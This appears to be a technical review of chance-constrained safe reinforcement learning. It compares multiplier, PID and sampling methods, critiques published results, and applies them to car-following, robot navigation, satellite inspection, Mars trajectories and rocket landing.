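$$L(\pi,\lambda)\ =\ J(\pi)\ -\ \lambda\,\big(p(\pi)-\alpha\big),$$

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. One training iteration goes as follows:

1. Estimate the current policy's violation probability by sampling, and call the estimate p̂.
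2. Add K(p̂ − α) to λ, where K is a positive step size. If the result is negative, set λ to zero.
3. Move the policy's parameters a small step in the direction ∇J − λ∇p.

The multiplier λ rises while the violation probability is above the limit and falls while it is below. If training settles at the limit, λ equals the extra reward the policy could earn per unit of extra violation probability. In the one-step example, λ is 0.97, the same as the penalty that gave a 5% violation probability, but here the algorithm finds the value without the designer's help.

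### Why penalties miss the target and multipliers oscillate

Training often does not settle. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* explains why by treating training as feedback control, like cooling a room to a set temperature. The violation rate corresponds to the room's temperature, α to the thermostat setting, and the weight on safety to the air conditioner's power.

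A proportional controller sets its output in proportion to the current error. The usual penalty method does the same, because it subtracts ½K_P(p − α)² from the objective when p is above α, which gives safety a weight of K_P(p − α) in the gradient. This weight falls to zero when the policy meets the constraint, while the reward still favors more risk. Training can therefore settle only where p is far enough above α for the penalty to balance the reward. In the one-step example, K_P = 10 ends at a violation probability of 10.5% instead of 5%, and K_P = 100 ends at 5.9%. Raising K_P further reduces the excess, but it also turns small changes in the estimated rate into large changes in the weight, and the policy starts to alternate between reckless and cautious behavior.

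An integral controller adds up all past errors, as the Lagrange multiplier λ does. This removes the permanent miss, since λ keeps rising as long as the policy violates the constraint too often. But λ is still rising while the violation rate falls toward α, and it peaks just as the rate reaches α. By then λ is too large, so the rate falls well below α before λ has come down. Once λ is low enough for the reward to dominate again, the rate climbs back and the cycle repeats.

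Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, had described this lag for constraints on expected cost, where the cost and the multiplier run a quarter of a cycle apart. Following a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, they wrote the training of parameters x under a constraint g(x) = 0 as the motion of a weight on a spring:

$$\ddot{x}\ +\ A\,\dot{x}\ +\ k_I\, g(x)\,\nabla g(x)\ =\ 0 .$$

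The last term acts as a spring that pulls x back towards the constraint. The matrix A, which depends on the curvature of the objective and the constraint, acts as friction. With little friction, x overshoots the constraint and swings back. If λ also includes a term proportional to the current error, A becomes A + k_P∇g∇gᵀ. The added matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it can only increase the friction.

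Stooke and colleagues also tried a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error changes and so lets λ rise before the cost reaches its limit. They cautioned that this term can cause instability. In a simulated task with a four-legged robot, the controller with all three terms damped the oscillations that persisted throughout training with the ordinary multiplier.

### Limiting the accumulated error

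A multiplier can also grow so large early in training that it takes a long time to come down, which control engineers call windup. Suppose α is 0.1% and the starting policy violates the constraint in half of its runs. Each iteration then adds about 0.5 to the accumulated error. Once every run is safe, the error is −0.001, so each iteration removes only 0.001. Ten iterations at the starting violation rate therefore take about 5,000 safe ones to undo, and the policy is needlessly cautious for most of that time.

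The separated proportional-integral Lagrangian method, or SPIL, combines the proportional and integral terms and stops adding to the integral while the error is large. Write e for the latest estimated violation rate minus α, I for the accumulated error, θ for the policy's parameters and η for the learning rate. Iteration k is

$$
\begin{aligned}
e_k &= \hat p_{k-1}-\alpha\\
I_k &= \max\big(0,\ I_{k-1}+s(e_k)\,e_k\big)\\
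\lambda_k &= \max\big(0,\ K_P\,e_k+K_I\,I_k\big)\\
\theta_k &= \theta_{k-1}+\frac{\eta}{1+\lambda_k}\big(\nabla J-\lambda_k\nabla p\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

In the car-following experiment, s = 0 for errors above 0.2, s = 0.3 for errors between 0.05 and 0.2, and s = 1 for smaller errors. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the size of the updates steady, giving the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and safety a weight of λ/(1 + λ).

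This table shows five iterations with α = 10% and the coefficients from that experiment. Every column uses the same made-up violation rates so that the weights can be compared, although in real training each weight would affect the next rate.

| Iteration | Violation rate | Penalty only (K_P = 12) | Multiplier only (K_I = 18) | SPIL: accumulated error | SPIL: weight (K_P = 15, K_I = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
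| 1 | 50% | 4.80 | 7.20 | 0 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 28% | 2.16 | 10.44 | 0.054 | 2.73 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.48 | 11.16 | 0.094 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 10% | 0 | 11.16 | 0.094 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 8% | 0 | 10.80 | 0.074 | 0 |

In iteration 4 the violation rate is exactly 10%, as intended, yet the multiplier is at its peak and gives safety 92% of the update. SPIL's weight has dropped to 0.06. Its accumulated error is 0.094, and would have been 0.62 if the integral had counted every error in full. That weight is probably too small to hold the rate at 10%, so the rate would drift up a little, and the integral would grow from those small errors until the weight was large enough.

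### Keeping two metres behind another car

The first test of these ideas was a simulated car that earns reward for driving fast and close behind another car, but has to stay more than two metres away. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which the front car drives at constant speed and random disturbances shift its position. The constraint is joint, meaning it limits the probability that the car gets too close at any of 80 steps, each a tenth of a second long.

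Earlier methods handled such a joint constraint with the union bound, by limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to α. Peng and colleagues' method, chance-constrained actor-critic (CCAC), uses the gradient of that expected number only for the direction of the safety update. It sets the weight on safety from the violation rate counted in 8,192 rollouts, and the weight is zero once that rate is below α. In control terms, CCAC is a proportional controller whose gain rises during training, which keeps the steady-state error small.

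Peng and colleagues compared it with a Lagrange multiplier on the union-bound surrogate, with fixed penalties, and with stochastic model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model at every step:

| Method | Safe runs (90% required) | Reward | Safe runs (99.9% required) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAC | 90.28% | 50.17 | 99.88% | 44.04 |
| Multiplier on the union bound | 99.72% | 31.84 | 99.43% | 29.89 |
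| Fixed penalty of 10 | 0.18% | 196.10 | 0.18% | 196.10 |
| Fixed penalty of 20 | 100.00% | 43.07 | 100.00% | 43.07 |
| Predictive control | 99.41% | 43.50 | 99.95% | 42.15 |

Halving the fixed penalty turned a policy that was always safe into one that almost never was, which shows how hard it is to pick a penalty by hand. The union-bound method reached 99.72% safety when the designer had asked for only 90%. Peng and colleagues blame this overcaution for its low reward, but overcaution can explain at most 7 of the 18 points between the union-bound method and CCAC, because the policy with a penalty of 20 was even safer and still earned 43.07. Noisy gradients probably explain much of the rest, since the union-bound method learned without the model. The method also fell short when 99.9% safety was required, which could not have happened if training had satisfied the surrogate.

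CCAC itself slightly missed the stricter requirement, with violations in 0.12% of runs instead of 0.1%. Peng and colleagues argue that small shortfalls make little difference, and report that safety fluctuated around the threshold by less than 0.5 percentage points. That argument is reasonable when α is 10%, but when α is 0.1%, an increase of 0.5 points could mean six times the tolerated number of violations. The training signal is also very coarse, because at a 0.1% violation rate a batch of 8,192 rollouts would contain only about eight violations.

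The SPIL experiment made the front car's speed random and shortened the horizon to 40 steps, with 4,096 rollouts per estimate and five training runs per method. Training with a penalty weight of 12 or 80 fell short of the required safety, and the weight of 80 also made training oscillate. The multiplier alone roughly met the constraint but oscillated when the requirement was 90%. SPIL met both requirements without regular oscillations and earned more reward than the multiplier alone. When training started from deliberately unsafe policies with 99.9% required, the version that counted every error in full quickly became completely safe and then stayed overcautious, as expected from windup.

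SPIL's average safety changed little with K_P, staying between 88.2% and 91.6% for values from 3.75 to 60, against a requirement of 90%. Safety varied more between runs, by ±6.6 points at K_P = 60. Even the best setting gave 90.0% ± 1.8%, so some of its policies presumably broke the constraint. Training that targets α exactly will produce some policies on either side of it, which the designer can allow for by training with a somewhat lower target violation rate.

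### What a known model buys, and what it costs

Both CCAC and SPIL smooth the violation record and differentiate through a model of the car's motion. CCAC converged within about 1,000 iterations, while the union-bound method, which had no model, took about 5,000. The SPIL experiment is a cleaner comparison because it changed only how the gradient was computed. With the model, SPIL reached the required safety in about 250 iterations, at least five times faster than with PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns from samples alone. PPO had to learn to predict future violations before it could reduce them.

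This approach requires a differentiable model with realistic noise. In the 2021 conference version of their paper, Peng and colleagues assume such a model is available. They reason that if the model's noise term is reasonable, a policy that is safe in the model will usually be safe in practice.

The SPIL work tested this on a real two-wheeled robot. The robot had to follow a straight path at 0.3 metres per second while another robot moved around in its way and took no action to avoid it. The model included execution noise in the robot's speed and turning rate, and similar errors in the obstacle's motion. The constraint required the centres of the two robots to stay more than 0.9 metres apart for 25 steps of 0.4 seconds with probability 99%. Each robot was modelled as a circle with a radius of 0.4 metres, so this left a gap of more than 0.1 metres between them. The obstacle transmitted its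 current motion to the robot but not its planned motion.

The researchers trained one policy in the model and ran it in five real scenarios. The robot drove around a slow obstacle, waited for a faster one to pass, and passed a third on the right. It also dodged an obstacle that suddenly turned towards it, and got past another that deliberately blocked its way back to the path. The robot kept the required distance most of the time.

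These runs show that the policy can cope with situations its model did not include, but they don't test the 99% figure. Even five runs without a violation would only have ruled out violation probabilities above 45%, at 95% confidence. The figure also describes the model, which the paper calls "relatively naive and inaccurate" and whose noise levels were chosen from experience. That model assumes the obstacle keeps its current velocity apart from random errors, so the 99% does not cover an obstacle that is trying to get in the way.

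### A gradient for the whole run

Without a differentiable model, an algorithm can use the score-function gradient. For the probability of staying safe from start to finish, Chen and colleagues give it this form:

$$\nabla_\theta \Pr(\text{safe run})\ =\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here G is 1 if every state in the run is safe and 0 otherwise. The usual gradient for reward multiplies an action's score only by the sum of the rewards that come after it. In this gradient, G multiplies the score of every action in the run, because one unsafe state makes G 0 no matter when it occurs.

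This makes the estimate noisy, and more so for longer runs. If a policy is always safe, the true gradient is zero, but G is always 1, so the estimate is a sum of T random scores. Each score averages zero, but the variance of the sum grows in proportion to T. For a single command with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, each score has a standard deviation of 10, and the sum over 200 steps has a standard deviation of 141. Replacing G with a violation record and reversing the sign would give the same gradient on average, and every estimate for the safe policy would be exactly zero.

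Chen and colleagues' improved version adds a critic, a learned function that predicts the probability q of staying safe after taking an action in a given state:

$$\nabla_\theta \Pr(\text{safe run})\ =\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} G_{0:t}\; q(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where G₀:ₜ is 1 if the run has been safe up to step t. A run that fails at step 150 now provides information about the actions before it, whereas the simpler estimate would be zero. The critic also replaces the luck of one particular run with an average over possible futures. Chen and colleagues prove that the weights on the scores vary less, but their proof leaves out the scores themselves, and they call the claim about the full gradient an intuition. For an always-safe policy the weights are still all 1, so the noise described above remains. An inaccurate critic also biases the gradient.

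Chen and colleagues' training algorithm updates the multiplier λ after each run. With α = 5% and the step size from their navigation experiment, an unsafe run raises λ by 0.0019 and a safe run lowers it by 0.0001, so the changes cancel out on average when one run in twenty is unsafe. They prove that the average safety of all the policies produced during training is at least 1 − α in the long run. Individual policies can still fall below that level. For α = 5%, policies that alternate between 90% and 100% safety would satisfy the guarantee. The proof assumes that the algorithm nearly solves the policy problem after each change of λ, but the experiments took only one gradient step.

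In a navigation task with five obstacles, safety averaged over training approached the required 95% with both gradients, faster and with less variation when the algorithm used a critic. A harder test was Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that had to keep its speed below 0.9 during the whole landing. Over ten training runs with a required safety of 95%, the average results were:

| Training method | Safe landings |
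|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Limit on expected cost | 89.0% |
| Whole-run gradient | 93.3% |
| Whole-run gradient with critic | 95.3% |

Only the version with a critic met the requirement, and its return came close to that of the unconstrained policy. In a driving task from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated safety problems, it was safe in 99.1% of runs with a return of 14.6. A method that limited the expected cost was safe in 89.4% with a return of 7.9. The training algorithms also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the chance constraint.

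Chen and colleagues also show that the best return under the union-bound surrogate is at most λ̂αT/(T + 1) below the best return under the true constraint, where λ̂ is the surrogate's multiplier. The possible loss is small when safety is easy to achieve, because λ̂ is then small. The result assumes that the policy class can represent any policy.

### Judging safety in short windows

The gradient for a whole run was still too noisy for long tasks. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a middle way between counting single unsafe steps and judging only the complete run. Their constraint looks at every window of N + 1 consecutive states:

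$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=N}^{T}\mathbf 1\{s_{t-N},\dots,s_t\ \text{all safe}\}\Big]\ \ge\ T+1-N-\alpha .$$

A run contains T + 1 − N windows, so the constraint allows at most α unsafe windows on average. With N = 0, the constraint is the union-bound surrogate, and with N = T, it is the original chance constraint. For any N in between, a policy that meets this constraint also meets the original, by the union bound over windows.

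Lengthening a short window may not bring the constraint closer to the original, although Chen and Paternain argue that longer windows do. A run with a single unsafe step in the middle contains one unsafe window if N = 0 but six if N = 5, so the longer window is six times as strict about that failure. Their algorithm avoids this problem because, like CCAC, it adjusts the weight on safety according to whether whole runs are safe, and it uses the windows only to shape the reward. The agent earns a bonus of λ at each step where the last six states were all safe, so it loses six bonuses for one unsafe step.

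They tested N = 5 on two simulated machines, a ball and a car, in three tasks each, with 200 steps per run and a required safety of 95%. Each cell gives the return and the share of safe runs:

| Task | Single steps (N = 0) | Windows (N = 5) | Whole run (N = T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 374; 60% | 380; 87% | 3; 61% |
| Ball, circle | 103; 63% | 143; 84% | 18; 81% |
| Ball, reach | 0.9; 66% | 1.5; 80% | −0.7; 76% |
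| Car, run | 241; 56% | 230; 88% | 71; 87% |
| Car, circle | 55; 75% | 64; 82% | 27; 96% |
| Car, reach | 1.2; 89% | 1.7; 88% | 0.0; 97% |

Training on windows gave a good compromise between return and safety in most tasks, but it never kept the required 95% of runs safe. Only training on the whole run did, in two of the car tasks, and there the return was low. The multiplier rises as long as more than 5% of runs are unsafe, so in most of these cases it must still have been rising when training stopped after 3,000 iterations, although Chen and Paternain describe the results as converged.

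### A convergence theory for linear systems

None of these methods comes with a guarantee that the policy you end up with is close to the best one that meets the constraint. Naha and Dey (2026), in *Model-free LQG Control with Chance Constraints*, sought such a guarantee for a much simpler class of problems. In linear-quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise,

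$$x_{k+1}\ =\ A x_k + B u_k + w_k ,$$

and the cost is a quadratic function of state and action. Naha and Dey minimise the long-run average cost, subject to a limit on how often a chosen weighted sum of the state variables exceeds a threshold. This is a per-step limit averaged over time, so it does not bound the chance of a crossing during a given run.

Their algorithm does not know A and B. A critic learns to predict future costs and violations from observed transitions, and an actor uses these predictions to improve the controller, which multiplies the state by a matrix and adds Gaussian exploration noise. An outer loop then adjusts the multiplier. The analysis has four main results:

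- After enough updates, the critic comes close to the best prediction its features allow, with high probability.
- If training starts from a controller that keeps the system stable, every update that lowers the Lagrangian (average cost plus weighted risk) keeps it stable too. The cost grows without limit as a controller approaches instability, while the risk is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so a falling total never crosses that edge.
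- For a fixed multiplier, the controller approaches the best one at a linear rate, which means that each update removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap.
- The Lagrangian problem has the same optimal cost as the original constrained problem, so the method loses nothing by replacing the constraint with a multiplier.

Besides linearity and Gaussian noise with a known distribution, the theory assumes full measurement of the state, independent training samples, a critic whose features fit the problem well, and at least one controller that meets the risk limit by some margin. The critic analysis also assumes bounded rewards, which a quadratic cost with Gaussian noise does not strictly satisfy.

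The proof of the linear rate has a more serious gap. It relies on the gradient of the Lagrangian never being smaller than the gradient of the cost alone. At the best controller for a given multiplier, the gradient of the Lagrangian is zero, so the gradient of the cost would also have to be zero, and a risk constraint could never change which controller is best. But in Naha and Dey's own simulations, the cost of the controllers changes with the multiplier. The linear rate may still hold, but this proof does not establish it, and the proof that the two problems have the same optimal cost builds on the same convergence result. The stability argument does not depend on the faulty step.

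Naha and Dey tested the algorithm on a simulated drone with four state variables and risk limits between 10% and 15%. Its controllers performed slightly worse than those of a method that knew A and B, but better than predictive control that planned five steps ahead with 20 sampled noise sequences. Longer plans and more samples would have improved the predictive control.

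## Spacecraft manoeuvres with execution errors

A spacecraft usually changes course with an impulse, a short burn that alters its velocity almost at once, and then coasts. A small error in the burn causes a position error that grows during the coast. For example, a velocity error of 10 millimetres per second carries the craft a metre off course every 100 seconds. Engineers know the laws of motion well, so they can simulate the path that follows from each random error and count how many paths are unsafe.

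### Photographing a satellite from a safe distance

In *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Carer and Abdin train a policy for a small spacecraft, the chaser, that photographs a satellite before a repair or refuelling mission. The simulated satellite is 13 metres across and resembles one of Europe's Galileo navigation satellites. The chaser moves between 100 viewpoints on a sphere of radius 50 metres and must not enter a keep-out sphere of radius 30 metres. The keep-out sphere extends well beyond the satellite, so a breach serves as a warning while the chaser is still some distance from a collision.

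The policy picks the next viewpoint, and a separate program calculates the impulse, which is the velocity needed to coast to that viewpoint minus the chaser's current velocity. The program tries 120 coasting times of up to half an hour and takes the shortest one that needs an impulse of at most 0.5 metres per second. It also blocks any viewpoint that would need a larger impulse or more fuel than remains, so the policy only has to learn about the keep-out risk.

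Most coasts are short compared with the satellite's 14-hour orbit, so the paths are roughly straight. A straight path between two viewpoints more than about 106° apart, as seen from the satellite, passes through the keep-out sphere. The chaser has to go around the sphere in shorter coasts to reach the far side safely.

### From a commanded impulse to a 0 or a 1

Each simulated transfer includes two Gaussian errors:

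1. The simulator adds a navigation error η to the true state s (position and velocity), with standard deviations of 0.5 metres and 5 millimetres per second. The policy and the impulse program see only the result, ŝ = s + η.
2. The policy picks a viewpoint, and the program computes the impulse Δv that would reach it from ŝ.
3. The simulator adds an execution error ξ to the impulse. Its standard deviation in each direction is 2% of the impulse's size, with a small minimum so that tiny burns also have some error.
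4. The simulator starts from the true state s, applies Δv + ξ, and follows the path to find its closest approach to the satellite's centre.
5. The cost c is 1 if that distance is below 30 metres and 0 otherwise.

The two errors combine because the impulse is planned for a slightly wrong position and velocity, and checking the planned path would miss both errors.

Carer and Abdin illustrate this with a grazing transfer whose planned path comes within 29.8 metres of the centre of the keep-out sphere. With the errors included, the path enters the sphere with a probability of 62%. If the closest approach has a Gaussian distribution around the planned value, its standard deviation is about 0.65 metres. Moving the planned path out to 30.2 metres would then change a check of that path from "fail" to "pass", but would lower the probability of entry only to 38%. Lowering it to 5% would take a planned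 distance of about 31.1 metres.

In training, the simulator runs each transfer once, so the grazing transfer costs 1 on 62% of attempts and 0 on the rest. The policy learns from the reward

$$R\ =\ 10\,g\ -\ 0.01\ -\ \lambda c,$$

where g is the newly photographed share of the surface that the viewpoints can cover. After every 1,024 transfers, a controller like that of Stooke and colleagues adjusts the multiplier λ according to the average of c. For α = 2%, λ settled near 0.38, which makes one breach as costly as losing 3.8% of the coverage. The grazing transfer would lose 0.62 times that on average, or about 2.4%. An extra hop costs only 0.1%, so a detour is usually the better choice.

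### What the risk budget buys

Carer and Abdin trained separate policies for five risk budgets (values of α) and tested each training run on 1,000 new inspections. They compared the policies with planners that always pick the allowed viewpoint showing the most new surface. Fuel use is given as total velocity change, in metres per second. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes transfers are independent and every inspection has the average number of transfers.

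| Planner | Breaches per transfer | Coverage | Fuel | Transfers | Chance of any breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, α = 1% | 0.52% | 98.6% | 10.6 | 23.2 | 11% |
| Learned, α = 2% | 0.47% | 98.7% | 11.5 | 24.7 | 11% |
| Learned, α = 5% | 1.90% | 98.5% | 13.0 | 27.7 | 41% |
| Learned, α = 10% | 3.30% | 97.8% | 15.2 | 32.1 | 66% |
| Learned, α = 20% | 13.28% | 98.3% | 15.4 | 32.1 | 99% |
| Fixed 5-metre margin | 1.14% | 98.2% | 9.2 | 19.2 | 20% |
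| Sampling at every decision | 0.38% | 99.2% | 9.3 | 19.3 | 7% |
| No keep-out check | 34.56% | 97.9% | 8.6 | 17.6 | over 99% |

Every learned policy stayed within its budget. However, the policy with a 10% budget had a breach rate only a third of that, and the 1% and 2% budgets gave practically the same breach rate, so Carer and Abdin are too generous in calling the risk "calibrated". This is probably because training includes exploratory choices that the final test leaves out, and because λ comes down slowly after it overshoots.

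Policies with stricter budgets used less fuel without losing coverage. This probably depends on the task. About ten well-chosen viewpoints cover 98.5% of the coverable surface, so the chaser can skip risky transfers without missing much. Fuel use rises with the number of transfers, because the shortest coast almost always needs an impulse near the limit, about 0.47 metres per second. Policies with looser budgets made more transfers, so they used more fuel. A larger penalty on breaches may lead the policy to finish sooner, since every transfer carries some risk.

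### Five per cent of what?

The constraint limits the average share of transfers that enter the keep-out sphere:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t\Big]\ \le\ \alpha ,$$

where T is the number of transfers in the inspection. It does not limit the probability that an inspection includes a breach. At 5% per transfer, ten independent transfers have a 40% chance of at least one breach, and these inspections take between 23 and 32. The policy trained for 5% breached on only 1.9% of transfers, but that still gives about a 41% chance per inspection.

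An operator who wants at most a 5% chance of any breach in 25 independent transfers needs a breach rate of about 0.2% per transfer, well below the strictest budget tested. At that rate, a training batch of 1,024 transfers would contain about two breaches, so λ would respond mostly to noise. It would be more direct to count only the first breach in each inspection and not divide by T, which would make the constraint a joint one.

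### A fixed margin or a risk budget

Mission designers often handle uncertainty by enlarging the keep-out zone by a fixed margin and then planning as if there were no errors. Here the margin was 5 metres, so planned paths had to stay at least 35 metres from the satellite's centre. Per transfer, the learned policy with α = 2% has less than half this planner's breach rate, as Carer and Abdin emphasise. But the policy makes more transfers, so its breach rate per inspection is closer to the planner's, roughly 11% against 20%, and it uses 25% more fuel. The reward does not penalise fuel use, and it penalises ten extra transfers only as much as losing 1% of coverage. The comparison includes five risk budgets but only one margin. A margin of six or seven metres might have matched the learned policy's breach rate while using less fuel.

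The main weakness of a fixed margin is that it does not adjust to the transfer. Suppose the closest approach has a spread of 1 metre on a short transfer and 3 metres on a longer one. With a margin of 5 metres, the probability of a breach is below one in a million on the first and 4.8% on the second. A 1% risk on each would require margins of 2.3 and 7 metres respectively.

A planner can calculate such a margin for each manoeuvre without any learning. *Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (Down, Plaks and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for CAPSTONE 02, a NASA mission planned to send two small spacecraft to lunar orbit in late 2027. The method uses the Gates model of burn errors, which includes fixed and proportional errors in both the size and the direction of the burn. The guidance program combines these errors with the navigation uncertainty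 to calculate an ellipsoid that contains the chaser's position with 99% probability. It looks for burns that keep the whole ellipsoid outside the keep-out sphere and checks 48 hours ahead, in case the chaser loses control.

If the errors are Gaussian, this requirement keeps the probability of being inside the sphere at any given moment below 0.04%, because most of the remaining 1% of the probability lies in directions away from the sphere. The calculation assumes that the chaser's motion relative to the target is close to linear. Down and colleagues found this approximation very accurate for most of the planned orbit, but less so near the Moon.

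Another option is a safety filter that overrides dangerous actions. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026) studies a spacecraft that must turn without pointing its instrument into a forbidden zone. With a fixed penalty in the reward, 2.66% of simulated runs violated the constraint, and with a filter none did. Carer and Abdin object that such filters do not let the designer choose a tolerated violation probability. Many designers would accept this limitation if the filter's model were reliable.

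### Sampling at every decision

The sampling planner is the strongest competitor. For each reachable viewpoint, it simulates 12 noisy transfers and rejects the viewpoint if more than 5% of them breach the keep-out sphere. One breach in 12 is 8.3%, so the planner accepts only viewpoints with no breaches. A transfer with a true risk of 5% passes this test 54% of the time, and one with a risk of 20% passes 7% of the time.

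This planner had fewer breaches than any learned policy, covered more of the surface and used less fuel. The comparison was unfair, though, because the planner drew its samples around the chaser's true state, which is not available to a real planner. Testing a version that used the noisy estimate would have shown how much access to the true state improved its results.

The learned policy's main advantage is that it avoids this sampling in flight. The sampling planner may need almost 1,200 simulated paths per decision, but simple formulas generate them, and the chaser often has minutes between burns. Carer and Abdin do not give computing times, so it is unclear how much avoiding the sampling helps in practice.

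### Steering 512 spacecraft at once

On a trip to Mars, an early error affects every later burn, and the spacecraft cannot wait somewhere safe while the planner chooses again. Chaudhary and colleagues train a policy for this trip on groups of simulated spacecraft that start in slightly different states. Their policy tolerated disturbances many times their expected size. The trip takes 349 days, with a burn about every 17 days. In each direction, the standard deviation is 1.5 million kilometres for starting position and 94 metres per second for starting velocity. No error is added to the burns, so the setup tests recovery from a wrong state.

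*Reinforcement Learning for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design of Interplanetary Missions* (2020) had earlier trained separate policies for errors in state, observation and control, and for missed burns. Those policies tended to approach Mars's orbit early, which left time to correct late errors but used more propellant.

Chaudhary and colleagues first use a conventional optimiser to find a path for a spacecraft with no uncertainty. The policy then learns how to correct it. At burn k, spacecraft i applies

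$$u_k^{(i)}\ =\ u_k^{\text{nom}}+\Delta u_k+K_k\big(x_k^{(i)}-\bar x_k\big).$$

Here u_k^nom is the precomputed impulse and Δu_k is a correction shared by every spacecraft. In the last term, the feedback matrix K_k converts the difference between the spacecraft's state x and the reference state x̄ into an adjustment to the burn. Each state has three components of position and three of velocity. The policy computes Δu_k and K_k from the average and spread of the group's states, the planned impulse and the time remaining, without using the states of individual spacecraft.

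This structure keeps the learning problem manageable, because the network does not have to learn how to reach Mars. It also limits the policy to corrections that are linear in the deviation, which may be too simple if the spacecraft drifts far from its path.

### The empirical quantile test

Training uses an ensemble of 512 trajectories to estimate whether each requirement holds with probability 95%. For arrival, the simulator takes each spacecraft's final distance to Mars and subtracts 577,000 kilometres, the radius of the planet's sphere of influence, where its gravity dominates. A positive result means that the spacecraft missed the sphere.

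The simulator sorts the 512 results from lowest to highest and takes the 487th, the first position that covers at least 95% of them. The policy passes if that result is zero or less, so up to 25 spacecraft may miss. If the result is positive, the reward falls by a fixed weight times that result. Unlike a count of misses, this penalty shrinks steadily as the miss gets smaller.

The same test applies to the impulse limit of 0.76 kilometres per second, but as a per-step constraint, checked separately at each burn. More than 5% of trips could therefore exceed the limit on at least one burn even if every test is passed. The designers have to choose the penalty weights by hand because the method has no multiplier that adjusts automatically.

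A plain quantile test has another weakness. With 100 samples and α = 5%, it passes any policy that has at most five violations in the sample. A policy that really violates the constraint 8% of the time passes 18% of the time. More samples help, but a policy close to the limit can still pass by luck:

| True violation rate | 100 samples, at most 5 violations | 512 samples, at most 25 | 512 samples, at most 17 |
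|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 92% | 99% | 72% |
| 5% | 62% | 50% | 4% |
| 6% | 44% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 8% | 18% | 0.4% | below 0.01% |

*CC-VPSTO* (2024), a method for planning robot motion, also distinguishes between meeting a constraint on a finite sample and meeting the true constraint. The usual remedy is to require a lower violation rate in the sample than the designer will tolerate in reality. *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments* (2022) attributes this formulation to Luedtke and Ahmed. The last column of the table uses this formulation, with a sample limit of about 3.3% for a true limit of 5%. The test now rejects more than a quarter of policies whose true violation rate is 3%, even though they meet the 5% limit.

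*CORE-RL* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval to bound a finished policy's true failure probability from the number of failures in independent runs. For example, five failures in 100 runs give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 10%. The interval is valid for any number of runs and any true failure rate.

Chaudhary and colleagues ran their final tests on 100,000 new trajectories, which largely avoids the small-sample problem because the standard error at a true rate of 5% is only 0.07 percentage points. They describe their guarantees as "empirical rather than analytic".

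### Cheaper trips and softer landings

With Gaussian starting errors, all 100,000 simulated spacecraft arrived inside Mars's sphere of influence. The 95th percentile of fuel use, measured as velocity change, was 12.66 kilometres per second, 5.5% less than the 13.40 required by an established robust optimisation method. The path without uncertainty required 10.06, so preparing for errors of this size added 2.60 kilometres per second at the 95th percentile.

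Part of the saving may come from aiming less precisely. The learned policy's average arrival point was about 108,000 kilometres off target in one direction, compared with about 400 kilometres for the other method. Both points are well inside the sphere of influence, but a spacecraft still has to reach its final orbit, and the comparison does not account for correcting that offset.

Chaudhary and colleagues also trained a policy with uniformly distributed starting errors with the same mean and standard deviation. Every spacecraft again arrived, but the 95th-percentile fuel use rose to 13.08. They call the method "distribution-agnostic" because it can train with any distribution it can sample. Each trained policy still depends on the distribution used in training, and they trained a new one for each case.

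When Chaudhary and colleagues added unseen disturbances to the Mars test, the policy still met the impulse limit. Fuel use fell slightly once the disturbances were strong enough to make the policy fail its other requirements, so low fuel use alone would have been a misleading sign of success.

The second task was a 20-second rocket landing from an altitude of 3 kilometres. The policy corrected the thrust every half-second while air resistance slowed the rocket and its fuel ran down. With Gaussian errors, the rocket used an average of 4,922 kilograms of propellant, only 28 more than on the path without uncertainty. With uniform errors, it used 6 kilograms more than with Gaussian errors. At least 95% of simulated rockets stayed below the thrust limit at each step. The limit on the rocket's sideways movement during descent applied only to the average path, so it did not bound the risk for an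 individual rocket.

The rocket landing task tolerated disturbances left out of training much less well than the Mars task did, because the rocket has only 20 seconds to correct itself. These disturbances raised the standard deviation of the horizontal landing position from 0.22 to 0.97 metres with Gaussian starting errors, and from 0.34 to 0.98 metres with uniform ones. The permitted maximum was 1 metre. If the extra spread grows in proportion to the disturbance, a disturbance about 3% stronger would have pushed the standard deviation past this limit in the Gaussian case.

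### What each design has to compute

| Design | Before flight | At each decision in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Learned inspection policy | 300,000 simulated transfers per training run | Check which viewpoints are reachable, then run the network once |
| Fixed margin | Choose the margin | Check reachability and the closest approach of each planned path |
| Sampling planner | Choose a noise model | Check reachability and simulate 12 paths per reachable viewpoint |
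| Mars policy | Find the reference path, then train on about 4 million groups of 512 trips (10 hours) | Estimate the state, run the network once and apply the feedback |
| Landing policy | Find the reference path, then train on about 2 million groups of 512 landings (6 hours) | The same, every half-second |
| CAPSTONE 02 guidance | Choose the motion and error models | Solve an optimisation problem and check the next 48 hours |

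Training takes a lot of simulation, but it happens on the ground. In flight, both learned designs need little computing and no random samples. This matters most for the landing, where the rocket must act twice a second and has little time to simulate alternatives.

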